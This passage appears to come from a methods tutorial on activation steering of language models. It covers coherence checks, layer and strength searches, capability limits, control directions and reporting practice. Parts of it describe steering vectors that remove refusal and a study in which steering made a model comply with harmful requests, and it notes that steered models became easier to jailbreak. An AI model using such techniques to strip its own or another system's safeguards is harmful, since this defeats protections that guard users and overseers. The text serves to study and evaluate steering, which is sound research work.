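The curves levelled off at almost the same value in both settings, differing by at most 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pinto warns against taking this as evidence that steering is similarly effective in both. If steering reduces refusal to zero in both settings, the final values match even if one setting had less refusal to remove. The largest effect is useful only if the text is still coherent at that strength, so Pinto measures coherence separately.

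### Cheap signs of breakdown

Most failures show up in measurements that don't need a judge model:

| Sign | Measurement | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Share of three-word sequences that repeat an earlier one | A repetition penalty hides the problem, and longer answers naturally repeat more |
| Improbable text | Average loss of the answer under the unsteered model | Successful steering also makes text less expected, and loops can look probable |
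| Answers that ignore the prompt | Loss of the answer with its own prompt, compared with its loss after a different prompt | Generic answers fit many prompts |
| Collapse | Number of words | Some good answers are short |

Repetition can be measured as the share of three-word sequences that repeat an earlier one. The text "the tower the tower the tower the tower" contains six three-word sequences but only two different ones, so its repeated share is 4/6, or 67%. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, values above 20% usually meant a visible problem in short answers. The measure had a correlation of −0.9 with the judge's scores for both fluency and instruction following, so it can replace the judge in a first search.

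Good steering also raises an answer's loss under the unsteered model. To account for this, Herbster and colleagues instruct the unsteered model to show the desired behaviour, then compute the loss of both the steered answer and the model's own answer under that instruction. The gap between the two losses shows how unnatural the steered text is for a model instructed to behave the same way. They use only the first 50 tokens, which makes answers of different lengths comparable but misses loops that start later.

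Loss alone can also fail to show that the output is stuck in a loop. After a few hundred repetitions of "E", the unsteered model assigns high probability to another "E", so the average loss falls even though the text is useless. Checking for repetition as well avoids this problem.

To detect answers that ignore the prompt, we can compute the loss of each answer twice, once after its own prompt and once after an unrelated one. For example, an answer about starting a business should have a much lower loss after a prompt on that topic. If the two losses are almost equal, the prompt had little influence on the text.

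Researchers set different limits for these checks. *Look Before You Steer* discards answers with fewer than five tokens, with one token repeated more than 15 times in a row, or with an average log-probability below −5, which is a perplexity of about 148. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, flag answers with fewer than four words, little variety in vocabulary, or more than 50% repeated three-word sequences. They accept a strength if at least 75% of the answers pass. Such limits catch collapsed text but allow a lot of awkward writing, so a strength that passes may still be unusable.

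### How broken text misleads a score

A score that counts refusals, lies or dangerous advice falls when the model starts writing nonsense, because nonsense contains none of these. The drop can look like an improvement.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example. They made a vector by subtracting a model's activations from those of a copy trained to write insecure code. Adding this vector to Qwen3.5-27B made it comply with harmful requests unrelated to code. The share of coherent harmful answers was 0.3% at α = 1, 37% at α = 2.5, 13% at α = 3 and zero at α = 5. Testing only α = 1 and α = 5 would make the vector seem safe.

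Average coherence fell from 94 out of 100 at α = 1 to 4 at α = 5, where only 4 of 313 answers were coherent enough to count. Cao and colleagues warn that the fall in unsafe answers at high strength doesn't mean the model has become safe again.

The error is worse when the score depends on particular words. The refusal detector in *Look Before You Steer* searches for phrases such as "I cannot". It agreed with an independent judge on 78% of answers overall, but on only 60% at a coefficient of 10 and 50% at 20, because it scored broken text as not refusing. This makes strong steering look ineffective in an experiment that aims to increase refusal, and makes broken text look like success in one that aims to remove it.

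Behaviour detectors can also count nonsense as a success. In *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026), steering made a model repeat Chinese characters, and a character detector counted this as a successful switch to Chinese. The paper therefore counts a behaviour only if enough of the answer's two-word sequences are distinct.

Fitting a smooth curve can give a misleading midpoint when the output breaks down at high coefficients. When Pinto steered OLMo-2-7B, running as an agent, towards refusal, the measured effect was almost complete at a coefficient of 30 and zero at 43. Only 23% of answers were coherent at 30, and 1% at 43. The fitting program put the midpoint at 37, where the effect was falling, which implied that the agent needed a coefficient about 20 higher than the chat model. The rising part of the data suggested that it needed one about 4 lower. Pinto excluded the result.

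The score also depends on how researchers count broken answers. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are broken and 9 of the remaining 10 show the behaviour. The score is 90% if we discard the broken answers and 9% if we count them as failures. Cao and colleagues divide by all the prompts, while *Look Before You Steer* discards broken answers, about a quarter of them at layer 20. Reporting the share of readable answers alongside the behaviour score lets readers calculate it either way.

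### Is there a universal threshold?

Half the activation norm doesn't work as a general threshold. Pinto's six chat midpoints differed by a factor of 479 as raw coefficients. Dividing by each model's activation norm reduced this to a factor of 22, so norms explain much of the variation, but the remaining spread is far too large for a universal rule. Without Gemma-3-12B, the factor was only 2.7, so such a rule can look convincing when tested on a few similar models.

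Earlier results also conflict with it. Zhou's fear vectors were already too strong at c ≈ 0.15 per layer, while Aparin and Gaintseva got most of the benefit at c ≈ 0.3. *Look Before You Steer* found that the strengths features needed differed by a factor of five, even at a single layer of one model.

Papers also define "the norm" differently. Berg and Kaiser use the root mean square, which gives extreme values more weight than the ordinary mean does. In the invented 20-token prompt with one extremely long activation, the median norm is 800, the mean is 1,577 and the root mean square is about 3,736. For an ordinary token in that prompt, "half the norm" could mean a relative strength of 0.5, 1.0 or 2.3. Berg and Kaiser avoid relying on a fixed fraction by choosing, for each model, the largest fraction at which its text stays coherent.

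For a single layer, half the median norm is a reasonable maximum strength for a first search. The best strength may be several times smaller, especially for difference-of-means vectors or when steering several layers.

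## Tuning the settings together and testing the result

No single layer or strength suits every model and behaviour, so each new vector needs its own search. But the best score in a search over many settings is partly luck. If 45 settings all produce the behaviour in half of all answers, and we test each on its own sample of 50 questions, the best will score about 65% on average. To avoid this bias, we can choose the setting on one set of questions and measure the final result on another.

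Picking a setting by hand is no safer than searching for one. In five Qwen3 models, Wu and colleagues counted a concept as steerable if its vector favoured the target over a control, the control's vector did the reverse, and random vectors did neither. At a hand-picked setting, two thirds of the way through the model with c = 1, the share of steerable concepts ranged from 25% to 88% across model sizes. When they chose the layer and strength on some concepts and tested on others, the share ranged from 71% to 100%. The second test also used more concepts, which accounts for some of the added stability.

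All five models did best at a relative depth of 0.8, the latest of the three depths tested. A later layer might have been better still, so there is reason to extend a search when the best setting is at the edge of its range.

### A complete search

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) applies the whole procedure to seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility, in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj splits the questions for each behaviour into three parts, one to make the vector, one to choose the settings and one for the final test. Sycophancy has 900, 300 and 300 questions, and corrigibility has only 204, 68 and 68. To measure capability, Raj uses questions from MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a description), with 4,418 for choosing the settings and 4,172 others for the final test.

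The behaviour score is the average probability of the matching answer. The search then runs as follows:

1. Make a difference-of-means vector at every layer, and rescale the vectors for all behaviours at that layer to a common length.
2. Steer at every layer with coefficients of −1 and +1, and find the layer with the largest gap between the two scores.
3. Test the nine layers centred on that one with coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. At each layer, add the largest increase in the behaviour to the largest decrease, and keep the layer with the highest sum.
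4. Measure capability at that layer for every coefficient. For each direction, choose the coefficient with the largest effect among those that stay within a stated limit on capability loss. If no coefficient qualifies, leave the model unsteered.
5. Freeze the layer and coefficient, then run the final tests. A failed test doesn't lead to a new search.

In a 32-layer model, steps 2 and 3 take 118 steered runs through the behaviour questions, compared with 256 for the full grid. The reduction in capability testing is larger, because the model answers the 4,418 questions for only eight settings. A shortlist of layers based on the geometry of the activations could replace step 2, and a search could also include steering only the first few tokens.

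Raj fixes the layer before measuring capability, so the search can miss a layer that has a slightly smaller effect but does much less damage to capability. Keeping the best two or three layers until step 4 would reduce this risk but require 8 to 16 more capability runs.

The sum in step 3 also suits only people who want to steer in both directions. If one layer can raise a score by 0.20 or lower it by 0.05, and another can raise or lower it by 0.14, the rule picks the second layer. The first layer is better for someone who only wants more of the behaviour.

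When several settings score almost the same, *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) chooses one in the middle of a stable stretch of the response curve over an isolated peak, which is more likely to be noise.

A search for a second behaviour can take less work than the first. Herbster and colleagues reused their coefficient ranges for new behaviours, though each new model needed its own search over layers. They used only 40 to 112 test prompts, because the differences between layers were large. Samples of that size are enough to find a good layer but too small to detect a capability loss of a point or two.

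### How strict a capability limit is

Raj allows a coefficient α at limit ε only if, for every benchmark k,

L_k(α) ≥ −ε

where L_k is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy. The interval comes from redrawing the questions at random 10,000 times, always keeping a question's steered and unsteered answers together. Raj tries limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points.

This rule requires evidence that a setting is harmless, which is very hard to get with a 1-point limit. Suppose steering turns 2% of a benchmark's 1,500 answers from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right. Accuracy hasn't changed, but the interval for the change runs from about −1.01 to +1.01 points, so the setting fails. With a 3-point limit, a setting with no net loss would fail only if it changed the correctness of about a third or more of the answers.

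*LocUS* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule. A coefficient qualifies if measured MMLU accuracy is at least 99% of the unsteered model's and perplexity on Wikipedia text at most doubles. Of the coefficients that qualify, the one with the strongest effect is chosen. Because the rule ignores sampling error, a harmful setting can qualify by chance.

When the limit on damage is generous, tuning also tends to choose settings that come close to it. In a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, their method reduced sycophancy from 57 to 15 on a 100-point scale, while perplexity rose from 10.7 to 20.4. Ordinary difference-of-means steering reduced sycophancy only to 42, but its perplexity was 11.4. We can't tell from these two points whether the new method is more precise or just stronger. We would need to plot the behaviour against the damage at every strength to find out.

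### Which settings held up

Raj's search selected layers 11 to 16 in the two Llama models and Mistral, at relative depths of 0.35 to 0.52. In Qwen2.5 it selected layers 17 to 19 of 28, at depths of 0.63 to 0.70. Earlier sweeps also peaked later in Qwen2.5 than in Llama models, but those sweeps used different kinds of test. Raj used multiple choice throughout, so much of the difference probably comes from the model rather than the test.

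The effects on behaviour carried over to new questions almost unchanged. Across 109 distinct settings, the average gain was 0.125 on the questions used to choose the settings and 0.124 on the test questions, and the rank correlation between the two sets of gains was 0.945. The correlation is high partly because the settings cover four models, seven behaviours and a range of strengths, and their effects differ a lot. A high correlation across such varied settings doesn't show that the search can reliably tell two neighbouring ones apart.

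Capability was less predictable. The table shows how many of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction received a non-zero coefficient, and how many of those passed both final tests. To pass, a combination needed a behavioural effect clearly above zero and a capability loss still within the limit.

| Limit on capability loss | Non-zero settings chosen | Passed both tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
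| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 38% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 73% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 77% |

At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings kept their behavioural effect, so nearly all the settings that failed did so on capability. Many of them may be harmless. A setting that barely passes such a strict test the first time usually passed partly by luck, and will often fail on new questions even if its true loss is zero. Raj also warns that the 1-point results depend heavily on sample size. Raising the limit from 3 to 5 points added only three successful settings, so there was little reason to accept the larger loss.

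### Does the direction matter?

A gain on new questions doesn't prove that the vector represents the behaviour. Any push of the same size might unsettle the model enough to change its answers. Raj therefore compared every chosen setting with 20 directions of each of three kinds:

| Control direction | How Raj made it | Settings where the real vector beat the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random direction of the same length | 105 of 109 |
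| Label-shuffled | The same examples, with positive and negative swapped at random within each pair | 79 of 109 |
| Equally disruptive | A random direction, scaled to change predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does | 92 of 109 |

To beat the controls, the real vector's effect had to exceed the 97.5th percentile of theirs. The average effect of each kind of control was close to zero, but this average is not very informative, because increases in the score in some draws can cancel decreases in others.

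Because edits of equal length can do very different amounts of damage, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, instead fix the disruption κ, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between unsteered and steered predictions on neutral prompts. For small edits, the change in a behaviour score s is then

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v · ∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

Here ∇s is the direction in which the score rises fastest, and the matrix F measures how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. With κ fixed, a vector scores well only if it changes the behaviour a lot relative to the disruption it causes.

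This control can matter a lot. When Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy at layer 28, random directions with the same κ produced 26% of the real vector's effect on average, so disruption alone made the model look less sycophantic.

Label shuffling has a different weakness. If all the difference vectors point in nearly the same direction, randomly swapping the labels in some pairs leaves a vector along the same line, in either direction. After rescaling, it may be almost identical to the real vector. In the same experiment, a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector. Only 4 of 320 had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had cosines above 0.8.

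The typical size of the cosine is approximately

A = √(mean of (dᵢ · v̂)²) / √(mean of ‖dᵢ‖²)

where dᵢ is the difference vector of pair i and v̂ is the real vector rescaled to length one. More pairs don't make A smaller, so a larger dataset won't fix the problem. Swapping exactly half of the pairs helps, because whatever all the pairs share then cancels. Luo and colleagues used a balanced design of this kind, in blocks of 16 pairs, in a later experiment.

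Another test is to apply the same vector in the opposite situation. A less sycophantic model should correct users who are wrong and still agree with users who are right. Luo and colleagues tested this with two models and two scoring methods. Steering improved the answers to mistaken users in all four cases but worsened the answers to correct users in three. In those three cases, the vector seems to have made the model more contrary rather than more truthful.

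### What the capability limit missed

Raj ran extra tests on the settings chosen at the 3-point limit. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average. Only 14 of the 56 individual changes were clearly drops, because the test had 64 problems and a 10-point fall is only six or seven problems. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and by more at higher relative strengths.

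Answer length may explain why the limit missed the loss in mathematics. An MMLU or ARC question needs only an answer letter, so steering affects very few generated tokens. A mathematics problem needs many steps, all of them steered, and one mistake can make the final answer wrong. A capability limit should therefore include at least one task with long answers.

The effects on behaviour didn't always appear in free text either. Raj gave the models 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

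| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) had already argued that multiple-choice scores don't capture how steering affects open-ended answers.

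The table also leaves out the worst failures. In Llama 3.1, 7 of 24 answers steered away from refusal and 5 of 24 steered towards hallucination had not finished after 4,096 tokens. Raj removed these prompts from all three conditions in the comparison for that model.

Raj didn't check the judge against human ratings, and automatic judges can disagree with people. Luo and colleagues required their automatic judge to reach 0.80 on a measure of agreement with three human raters. It reached 0.56, so they based their main conclusions about free text on the human ratings.

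### New conditions, and a prompt for comparison

A frozen setting may also fail on inputs that differ from the test set. When Raj made sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, or the reverse, 14 of 16 effects kept the right sign. But when a vector had clearly worked on its own topic, its effect on the other topic was typically less than half as large.

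Ding and colleagues also found that steering often weakened when they changed the format or wording of a question. Scores fell furthest and most consistently, to about 50%, when questions were encoded in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The small models they tested may have been unable to decode those questions.

Side effects can grow even when steering still works as intended. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) reduced needless refusals without weakening the models' general abilities or their refusal of plainly harmful requests, but the steered models became much easier to jailbreak. Tests should therefore cover closely related behaviours, using both ordinary and hostile prompts.

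An ordinary instruction is the most useful comparison because it takes almost no effort. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, using 15 measures of steering and its side effects. Any activation steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than a tailored prompt also caused more side effects overall. In the smaller model, the gain from difference-of-means steering was 0.31 on a two-point scale, both in English and in four other languages, but the loss of relevance to the instruction rose from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages.

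### An invented run

In this made-up example, a team wants a 32-layer chat model to ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. They have 200 ambiguous requests for making the steering vector, 100 for choosing the settings and 100 for the final test. They will steer every generated token. Before starting, they decide that at least 95% of answers must be readable and that the confidence interval for the change in exam accuracy must not extend below −2 points.

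They first steer each layer at c = 0.2. Layer 13 does best, with the model asking a question 41% of the time, compared with 12% without steering. They then test layers 10, 13 and 16 over a range of strengths. The first number in each cell is the share of answers that are readable and ask a question, and the second is the share that are readable.

| | Layer 10 | Layer 13 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
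| Median activation norm | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| Length of the difference of means | 2.5 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| c = 0.1 | 16% / 100% | 22% / 100% | 19% / 100% |
| c = 0.2 | 28% / 99% | 41% / 99% | 35% / 100% |
| c = 0.3 | 39% / 93% | 63% / 97% | 58% / 98% |
| c = 0.4 | 31% / 71% | 66% / 88% | 71% / 96% |
| c = 0.5 | 14% / 38% | 42% / 59% | 60% / 81% |

Layer 13 did best in the first scan, but layer 16 can be steered more strongly and does better within the readability limit. The team tests each of the three best settings within that limit on 2,000 exam questions.

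| Setting | Asks a question | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, c = 0.4 | 71% | −1.4 points | −2.8 to 0.0 |
| Layer 13, c = 0.3 | 63% | −0.9 | −2.1 to 0.3 |
| Layer 16, c = 0.3 | 58% | −0.5 | −1.6 to 0.6 |

Only the last setting stays within the limit, so they fix the layer at 16 and c at 0.3. The vector they add has length 0.3 × 20 = 6, which makes it 0.86 times the difference of means.

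On the 100 test requests, the steered model asks a question 54% of the time, compared with 13% without steering. The best of 20 equally disruptive random directions reaches 19%. On new exam questions, the interval for the change in accuracy is again entirely above −2 points.

The team then tries 100 clear requests. The steered model asks a needless question in 29% of cases, up from 3%, so the vector has mostly made it ask more questions in general. With a one-sentence system prompt instead, the model asks a question on 72% of the ambiguous requests and 9% of the clear ones. The team should use the prompt unless they can't rely on one, for example because users might override it.

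### What to report

Readers need enough detail to repeat an experiment and to judge whether its settings were fair.

| Part | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, numerical precision and chat template |
| Vector | The examples, the token that supplied the activations, and the vector's length before any rescaling |
| Place | Layer number, whether the vector goes in before or after that layer, and which tokens receive it, including in later turns |
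| Strength | The coefficient, the length of the added vector, the activation norm and the tokens used to measure it |
| Search | Every setting tried, the rule for choosing, and the data behind the choice |
| Generation | Sampling settings, any repetition penalty and the maximum answer length |
| Scores | Number of examples, confidence intervals, unsteered scores, the share of broken answers and how they count |
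| Comparisons | Control directions, a prompt, and results over the whole range of strengths |

Many tests are small, so their results are imprecise. *Sweep Less, Steer More* uses 50 multiple-choice questions, which gives a result of 50% a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. It relies on medians over 15 combinations of model and behaviour, which are safer than the result for any single combination.

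A report should say whether the same data was used to choose the settings and to test them. Xenos and colleagues used cross-validation to choose two settings of their method, but then picked the strength with the best score, and they state that they did not cross-validate this choice. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose each method's strength on the data they used for evaluation.

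Some common mistakes make steering look better than it is, and others make it look worse:

| Mistake | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Reporting the best score from the search | Too good, especially with many settings and few questions |
| Removing broken or endless answers | Too good, because the worst failures disappear |
| Testing capability only with one-letter answers | Too good, because damage to long answers stays hidden |
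| Testing only situations that call for the behaviour | Too good, because a general shift looks like better judgement |
| Taking the layer or strength from another model | Usually too bad |
| Using a grid that is too coarse or too narrow | Too bad, because it can miss the usable range |
| Setting a tight capability limit with few questions | Too bad, because harmless settings fail |
| Comparing methods at one strength each | Either, depending on how hard each one pushes |

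The comparison by Yang and colleagues may be somewhat too harsh for this reason. They steered at layer 20 in both Gemma models for every single-layer method, although the models differ in depth. A search over layers might have narrowed the gap between these methods and the prompt, but nobody has yet shown that it would close the gap.
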